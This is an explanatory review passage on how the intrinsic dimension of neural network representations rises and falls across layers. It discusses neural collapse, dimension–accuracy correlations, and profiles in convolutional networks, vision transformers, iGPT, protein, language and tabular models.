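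They then estimated how much each change contributed to capacity by replacing the manifolds with balls. Balls with the measured dimension but the manifolds' original radius at the input reproduced from 90% of the capacity in early layers to 55% in the last ones. Changing only the radius improved capacity slightly. This is good evidence that the lower manifold dimension is the main reason the categories become easier to separate.

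The result does not automatically apply to intrinsic dimension, though. Cohen and colleagues also created manifolds by shifting a single picture horizontally and vertically. Two numbers describe every such image, so the intrinsic dimension cannot exceed two at any layer. Yet the manifold dimension fell sharply after the pixel layer. Manifold dimension measures how widely a manifold spreads in the directions that matter for separating it from others with a flat boundary. This spread can change a great deal while the number of coordinates needed to describe the manifold stays the same.

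### Neural collapse

At the end of a network, training can come close to the extreme case in the noise model, with one point per category. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image collections. They continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four changes appeared in the last hidden layer and the output weights:

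1. The activations for each category shrank towards their mean.
2. The category means approached equal lengths, measured from the overall mean, and equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible.
3. The output weights for each category lined up with its mean.
4. The network increasingly chose the category with the nearest mean.

For $C$ categories, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 categories, the angle is about 90.06°, so the means are almost perpendicular.

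In a fully collapsed layer, two measures of dimension give very different values. Each class manifold is a single point, so its intrinsic dimension is zero. But the 1,000 class means spread equally along 999 linear directions, so the participation ratio for a balanced mixture of classes is 999.

Partial collapse need not lower a TwoNN estimate, because shrinking a category's cluster equally in every direction leaves the ratios between neighbour distances unchanged. The estimate can fall only if the cluster shrinks more in some directions than in others. Doimo's average estimate for single categories at the output of ResNet-152 is 19, which is far from zero.

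Neural collapse can explain at most part of the fall. Papyan and colleagues measured it only at the end of the network, whereas the estimated dimension starts to fall in much earlier layers. Training of many standard ImageNet networks also probably ends before the phase in which they observed the collapse.

They found that accuracy on new images and resistance to deliberately misleading changes both improved as collapse progressed. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training images accompanied worse performance on new images or new tasks, so tight clusters of training images don't guarantee that new images will fall in the right clusters. It also shows a ResNet-18 whose activations for new CIFAR-10 images did not collapse.

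### Do 1,000 categories require ten dimensions?

Ansuini and colleagues suggest a reason why the output dimension is about ten in ImageNet networks. If each dimension carries one yes-or-no distinction, $d$ dimensions can label at most $2^d$ categories. With 1,000 categories, this requires

$$d\ge\log_2 1000\approx 10.$$

The argument depends on the assumption of a binary code. Without it, a single dimension can hold any number of categories. Suppose the last hidden layer places every image on a circle at some angle $t$, and category $k$ has its own angle $t_k=2\pi k/1000$. Let the output score for category $k$ be

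$$s_k=\cos(t-t_k)=\cos t_k\cos t+\sin t_k\sin t.$$

Each score is a weighted sum of the two hidden activations $\cos t$ and $\sin t$, as in an ordinary output layer. The category whose angle is closest to $t$ gets the highest score. Each of the 1,000 categories therefore has the highest score for some value of $t$, even though the outputs lie on a one-dimensional curve.

Such a code would be fragile. At the exact angle for one category, that category scores 1 and the next best scores only about 0.00002 less, so a tiny error could change the answer. A practical network may well need more dimensions to keep the categories apart. The number needed depends on the noise and the required margin, not just on $\log_2$ of the number of categories.

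The measurements give the bound little support either. Each output value in the profiles comes from images of a single category, which do not have to encode 1,000 different labels. The bound would also rise from 3.3 for 10 categories to 6.6 for 100, but going from 10 to 100 categories made no significant difference to the dimensionality in the ResNet of Recanatesi and colleagues. The match between the bound and the measured value of about ten is probably a coincidence.

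### Last-layer dimension and accuracy across 14 networks

The best-known reason to care about the fall is its link to accuracy. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer in their fourteen ImageNet networks, this time using training images from all categories together. The estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates tended to be more accurate. Accuracy was measured by top-5 error, the share of new images for which the correct category is not among the network's five highest-scoring categories. The estimates correlated with this error at $r=0.94$ across all the networks and at $r=0.99$ among the five ResNets alone.

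If the fourteen networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.82 to 0.98. But thirteen belong to two families of closely related networks, VGG and ResNet, and the other, AlexNet, has the highest dimension and the highest error. Networks that differ in dimension also differ in depth, age and design, any of which could affect accuracy.

The sampling also makes the correlation with accuracy harder to interpret. Each estimate used about 1,800 images from 1,000 categories, or fewer than two per category on average. With random sampling, nearly half the images would have fewer than two others from their own category in the sample, so at least one of their two nearest neighbours would have to come from a different category. The estimate therefore depends on how the categories are arranged as well as on the class manifolds. Since good classifiers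 arrange categories differently from poor ones, the correlation does not show that compressing each class manifold improves accuracy.

Ansuini and colleagues also trained 50 copies of a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point. The correlation between dimension and accuracy across the copies was −0.003, so dimension did not help to choose among well-trained copies of the same network. The researchers attribute the near-zero correlation to the small differences in accuracy between the copies, which is plausible.

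### Shuffled labels and overfitting

A stronger test is to train a network on shuffled labels, which leave it nothing to learn that applies to new images. Ansuini and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, training their small convolutional network until it reproduced every shuffled label. The estimated dimension, which falls towards the output when the labels are correct, instead grew considerably in the second half of the network and almost reached ten, the number of output units.

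A natural explanation is that a network learning digits with their real labels can ignore differences between two handwritten sevens, whereas a network memorizing shuffled labels has to preserve the details that tell them apart. The noise penalty alone cannot explain the contrast, because if hidden activations could take any values, the penalty would favour one point per label whether the labels were real or shuffled. The fall also requires a real relationship between images and labels that the layers can use.

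This control makes it unlikely that architecture alone causes the fall in dimensionality in the digit network. But it tested only one small network on a simple set of images, and the training settings differed between the two versions of the network.

A rising dimension also does not always signal overfitting, in which a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones. The late rise that Ansuini and colleagues saw while training a VGG-16 came without substantial overfitting. Earlier work had proposed using dimension in the last hidden layer as a warning sign of overfitting, but they conclude that its usefulness may depend on the network and the data.

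### Tests on self-supervised models

Later studies looked for the same correlation in self-supervised models, which learn from images without category labels, for example by producing similar activations for two altered copies of one photograph. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, tested 28 such models trained on ImageNet. The TwoNN estimate had almost no correlation with classification accuracy ($r=0.12$).

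Dimension became useful only when Lu and colleagues combined it with a second measure, "cluster learnability". They grouped the activations into clusters and tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict which cluster an image belonged to. Cluster learnability correlated with accuracy at 0.74. The sum of the two measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, correlated at 0.92. A higher dimension raises a model's score in this sum, the opposite of the 2019 result. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model trained without labels needs enough complexity to keep information about many possible categories.

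In 2026, Mordacq and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between dimension and accuracy across 33 pretrained models. They estimated dimension from 50,000 images with IdEst, their minimum-spanning-tree estimator, and measured accuracy by training a linear classifier on each model's final activations. On ImageNet, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was −0.74. The correlation was also negative on three other image collections, and when they estimated dimension on ImageNet but measured accuracy on a different collection.

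| Study | Networks | Estimator | Correlation of dimension with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 14 ImageNet classifiers | TwoNN | −0.94 (with the sign reversed from error to accuracy) |
| Ansuini and colleagues | 50 retrainings of one VGG-16 | TwoNN | −0.003 |
| Lu and colleagues | 28 self-supervised models | TwoNN | 0.12 |
| Mordacq and colleagues | 33 pretrained models | Minimum spanning tree | −0.74 (rank correlation) |

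The correlation therefore holds in one larger sample beyond the original fourteen networks, but it is not a general rule. The two self-supervised studies used different estimators and different models. The 2026 sample includes much larger models, including one with seven billion parameters, so model size and training data could influence both dimension and accuracy. Models trained to match images with text deviated most from the trend. Running both estimators on both sets of models would show whether the disagreement comes from the estimator or the models.

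Mordacq and colleagues also tried choosing training settings by picking the model with the lowest dimension. For the training method I-JEPA, this gave an accuracy of 66.4%, close to the best available 66.5%. For two other methods, VICReg and DINO, it gave 65.5%, compared with 69.1% for the best settings. These choices were far better than the worst settings, which gave between 37.5% and 49%. Low dimension is therefore a useful but imperfect guide for choosing settings when labels are unavailable.

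A theorem by Konz and Mazurowski may explain the link. If a network fits $N$ training examples perfectly and its last hidden layer has dimension $d$, its expected loss has an upper bound that scales as $N^{-1/d}$. With the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, lowering $d$ from 25 to 12 would reduce this factor from 0.57 to 0.31. This is less than a twofold change, while the top-5 errors of AlexNet and ResNet-152 differ more than threefold. An upper bound also does not determine the actual error, as Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge, so two models with the same dimension can perform differently.

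### When higher dimensionality helps

By linear measures, however, higher dimensionality often goes with better performance. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) computed the effective dimensionality of 568 convolutional layers, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They then used each layer's activations to predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict responses to new images better. These layers also made new categories easier to learn.

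This is compatible with the 2019 correlation. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature map over its positions and counted linear directions across a broad mixture of images, while a nearest-neighbour estimate depends on small differences between similar images. The tasks also differ, and directions that are useless for telling the training categories apart may be needed to classify new ones or to match the brain.

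Mordacq and colleagues observed both trends in a single model, DINO. During training, its estimated intrinsic dimension fell while the effective rank of its activations rose, and its accuracy improved. Across their 33 models, the rank correlation between effective rank and accuracy was 0.49, weaker than the negative correlation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy. Both comparisons require care because a layer's width limits its effective rank, and Elmoznino and Bonner recommend comparing effective dimensionality only between similar architectures. For that reason, most of the layers they studied came from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

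## How far the profile extends to other data, training goals and architectures

Researchers have found that dimensionality rises early and falls late in networks that classify X-rays, imitate human decisions, match photographs with captions and process text. But the position of the peak varies widely, and some networks have two peaks or almost no rise. A weak or missing rise does not necessarily mean the measurement was wrong. AlexNet has a weak rise on photographs, while small networks trained on ordinary handwritten digits or on artificial hierarchical data have none. The late fall can also be absent, most clearly in networks that must reconstruct their input.

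### Natural and medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, compared four collections of natural images with seven collections of medical scans. They trained three VGG networks and three ResNets on each collection to tell two categories apart, such as brain scans with and without bleeding. Each network trained on 1,750 images until it fitted them as well as it could. Konz and Mazurowski then ran the Levina-Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours on the same images, with both categories together. The table gives averages over the six networks:

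| Images | Highest estimate | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 39 | 0.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
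| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

The average peak depth is 0.57 for natural images and 0.35 for medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, so the network can start compressing earlier. (They call the two numbers peak dimensions in their text, but their table shows that they are depths.)

The evidence that natural and medical images generally peak at different depths is weak. ImageNet photographs peak at the same depth as three of the medical collections, and knee X-rays peak later. If one picked four of the eleven collections at random, their average peak depth would differ this much from that of the other seven about 9% of the time. The two latest natural peaks also come from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which Konz and Mazurowski enlarged to 224 by 224. Each original pixel then covers a 7 by 7 block, so the first 3 by 3 kernels pick up very little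 detail, and this alone could delay the rise. Enlargement cannot be the whole explanation, because the enlarged digits peak only slightly later than ImageNet.

For prostate scans, the estimated dimensionality peaks 5% of the way through the network, so it can rise very little even in an ordinary classifier. The peak of 39 for ImageNet does not contradict the earlier peaks of 100 to 120, because those came from applying TwoNN to one category at a time in networks trained on over a million images.

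Konz and Mazurowski also found that the peak was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the pixels, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eleven collections. They suggest that the networks don't need to compress the data to the fewest possible coordinates. But the true dimension cannot double in such a network, so the factor of two more likely reflects how the early layers change the distances between neighbours. Using the same images and estimator for both quantities may also have strengthened the correlation, since any bias would affect both.

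### Dataset dimension and the number of training examples

The dimension of the pixels matters for training as well. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated it for seven popular collections, using the Levina-Bickel estimator with harmonic averaging:

| Collection | 3 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 19 |
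| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

The estimates rise with the number of neighbours, whereas noise or a high true dimension would usually make them fall. Near-duplicate images are a likely reason for the rise, since they lower an estimate based on very few neighbours. CelebA contains many photographs of the same people, and its estimate nearly triples.

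To check the estimator on realistic pictures, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They varied only ten of the numbers and kept the rest at zero, so the true dimension of the resulting dog pictures could be at most ten. The estimates settled near ten as the number of pictures grew to 2,000. This result supports the low estimates in the table more than the high ones, because the same estimator gave only 35.7 for a 70-dimensional cube.

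Higher-dimensional data should need more training examples. If $N$ images lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new image to the closest training image shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, use this to derive an approximate upper bound on the loss $L$ for new images, similar to their bound for the last hidden layer:

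$$\log L\lesssim-\frac{1}{d}\log N+\log K+a.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the dataset and $a$ is a constant. $K$ is the "label sharpness", the largest ratio, over all pairs of images, of the difference between their labels to the distance between them. Halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as many images, about a thousand times for $d=10$ and a million times for $d=20$.

Pope and colleagues tested the prediction that images of higher dimension take more examples to learn by training a ResNet-18 to distinguish two dog breeds in pictures generated by BigGAN. The network needed many more pictures to reach the same accuracy when they varied 128 of BigGAN's random inputs instead of 16. Changing the picture size from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels made little difference. Real image datasets of higher estimated dimension also tended to need more examples, with exceptions when the training sets were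 small.

Properties other than dimension also affect error. Konz and Mazurowski found much larger errors on medical images than on natural ones, even at similar dimensions and training-set sizes. Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 times higher for the medical collections, meaning that the two most similar images with different labels were about 2.5 times closer together. For example, a small tumour changes an image's label but alters very few of its pixels.

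### A network fitted to human decisions

Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, trained the same network architecture on the same pictures with two different goals. The pictures came from an online game in which players indicate the direction of a central bird and ignore the birds around it. One kind of network only had to give the correct direction, while the other had to reproduce one player's choices and reaction times. They trained 75 networks of each kind, one for each player, and each network had six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

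Jaffe and colleagues computed the participation ratio for 5,000 new pictures, after centring the activations by the direction of the central bird. The ratio rose slightly over the first four layers, almost identically in both kinds of network. It then rose sharply in the last two convolutional layers, much more so in the networks fitted to players, and fell in the fully connected layer. The peak therefore comes near the end of the network, far later than in ImageNet classifiers.

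The architecture, pictures and initial weights were the same, so the training goal must have caused the larger late rise. Jaffe and colleagues point out that players' reaction times depended on where the birds appeared and how they were arranged, so a network that predicts reaction times has to represent these details. In the same layers, information about the bird's direction had spread across more units, so single units carried less of it, but a linear classifier could still read it from all the units together.

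They suggest that the slight early rise comes from the removal of correlated low-level features, which they expect to be strong because every picture has the same background. But centring subtracts anything that is identical in every picture, so a constant background does not itself add a dominant direction of variance. It can still limit the variation to the places where birds appear.

Using a linear measure instead of TwoNN probably does not explain the late peak by itself, since the participation ratio, a linear measure, rose early in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

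### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, called tokens, and represents each one by a vector. The vectors keep the same length from layer to layer, and a step called attention passes information between them. To get one point per image, researchers usually average the vectors or use the class token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole image. Schulte and Rügamer chose the class token in their analysis, reasoning that it holds everything needed for prediction.

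Some increase is expected in any vision transformer when dimension is measured on the class token alone. The token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is zero until attention adds information from the patches. The proof that true dimension cannot rise applies to all the tokens of a layer together, because together they determine the next layer. The class token's true dimension can rise because its next value also depends on the other tokens. This reason for an increase does not apply to complete convolutional layers.

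In *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Zhenhan Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used neighbour-distance ratios to estimate the dimensionality of representations in two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. DINOv2 learns from unlabelled photographs, and CLIP learns to match images with captions. In both, the estimate rose over the earlier layers and fell over the later ones. Huang and colleagues interpret this as feature generation followed by feature selection, and argue that the later layers discard details that could reveal a generated image.

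One detector of generated images blurs an image slightly and measures how much its class token changes. The token tends to change more for generated images than for real ones. The detector uses labelled images only to choose the best layer, which for CLIP was layer 13 of 24. On a benchmark of eight image generators, it scored a random generated image higher than a random real one 93% of the time. The best earlier method without training, which uses the final layer, achieved 81%.

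Zhenhan Huang and colleagues chose the layer by its detection score, so their result shows that middle layers can be more useful than the last one, but not that high dimension is the reason. A middle layer could also score best because it still represents fine texture.

A similar profile appears in the outputs of attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention step. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) applied TwoNN to the output of each head in vision transformers trained with different goals. The estimates tended to rise over the first half of the network and fall towards the last few layers. The gap between linear and TwoNN estimates was small in the early layers and grew with depth, which the paper interprets as increasing nonlinearity.

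Other inputs and measures can give a different shape. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) gave time series to CLIP and a related model, SigLIP 2, and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance at each layer. The count peaked twice, and representations from the layers at the first peak were best for classifying the time series. This does not contradict the single peak found in the image study, because both the inputs and the measure were different.

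### Models that reconstruct their input

Image GPT (iGPT) is a transformer that generates a picture pixel by pixel, predicting each colour from the pixels before it. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured three versions with TwoNN. They used 90,000 ImageNet photographs, sampled in the same way as for ResNet-152, and averaged the vectors over all pixel positions:

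| Version | Parameters | Picture size in pixels | Highest estimate | Second peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 76 million | 32 by 32 | 25 | None |
| Medium | 455 million | 48 by 48 | 28 | Shallow |
| Large | 1.4 billion | 64 by 64 | 32 | Clear |

In the medium and large versions of iGPT, the estimated dimension falls to about 22 at a relative depth of roughly 0.4, then rises. In all three versions, the output value is close to the input value. Valeriani and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Although iGPT is trained without category labels, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its own category is also highest at a depth of about 0.4, reaching 35% in the large version. In ResNet-152, however, this share increases most in the last few layers.

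The second peak is modest. Using Gride, Doimo found a minimum of 24.2 in the large version and a second peak of 28. The first peak was complete after 260,000 training steps, while the second was still growing after 520,000. Doimo suggests that the network first learns abstract features and then refines the details of its pictures, but concedes that there is no neat interpretation yet.

The larger versions also received more detailed pictures, so the increase in peak height may not be due to model size. Averaging over positions also complicates the comparison with convolutional networks. When Valeriani and colleagues averaged the feature maps of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the estimates were lower, especially in the early layers, but still rose and then fell through the network. Averaging and low resolution may therefore explain much of the gap between 25–32 in iGPT and about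 100 in ImageNet classifiers.

Protein models show more clearly that the estimate can rise at the end of the network. The ESM-2 models are trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. On about 25,000 protein sequences, the TwoNN estimate peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, dropped to between 5 and 7, then climbed back towards its input value. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the climb to the task, which requires the last layers to recover specific amino acids.

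The training target also affects which layer has the most useful features. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that classification accuracy increased up to the last layer in four vision transformers, including DINOv2 and MAE, but was highest in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image. MAE also reconstructs missing patches, but it uses a separate decoder to do so, so the features in the last layer measured do not have to resemble the input.

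### Language and tabular models

The position of the peak also varies among language models. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Emily Cheng and colleagues applied Gride to five language models with 32 layers each, using the vector of the last token (a word or part of a word) in each 20-token passage. In four models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second, usually smaller peak near the end. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) places the TwoNN peak of its own language models in the middle-to-deep layers.

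Shuffling the words kept the estimate low throughout, and untrained models had no peak. The rise therefore depends on both training and the structure of the text. As with the class token, part of the rise may come from measuring a single vector, which at first represents only the last token and later includes information about the other 19.

Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers for grammar and meaning reached nearly their best accuracy in the layers where dimensionality peaks, whereas Valeriani and colleagues associated meaning with the low-dimensional layers after the peak. The two teams used different summaries of the input (the last token or the average) and different tests of meaning (trained classifiers or the labels of nearest neighbours), so the results don't show that language and image models organize meaning in opposite ways.

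Tabular models predict the labels of some rows in a table from other rows whose labels are known. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help*, studied the 24 main layers of one such model, TabPFN-3, on 272 datasets. The number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance rose sharply in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the output. A model with random weights had a different profile.

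Datasets with a stronger late fall also had a larger increase in the separation between categories. Gong and colleagues treat this as an association, not as proof that compression causes separation. The association may partly result from their method, which counts dimensions across all categories together. When each category forms a tight cluster, as in neural collapse, most of the variance lies in the directions that separate the categories. The count can then fall even if the intrinsic dimension within each category stays the same, so this late fall is not comparable with the late fall in single-category TwoNN profiles.
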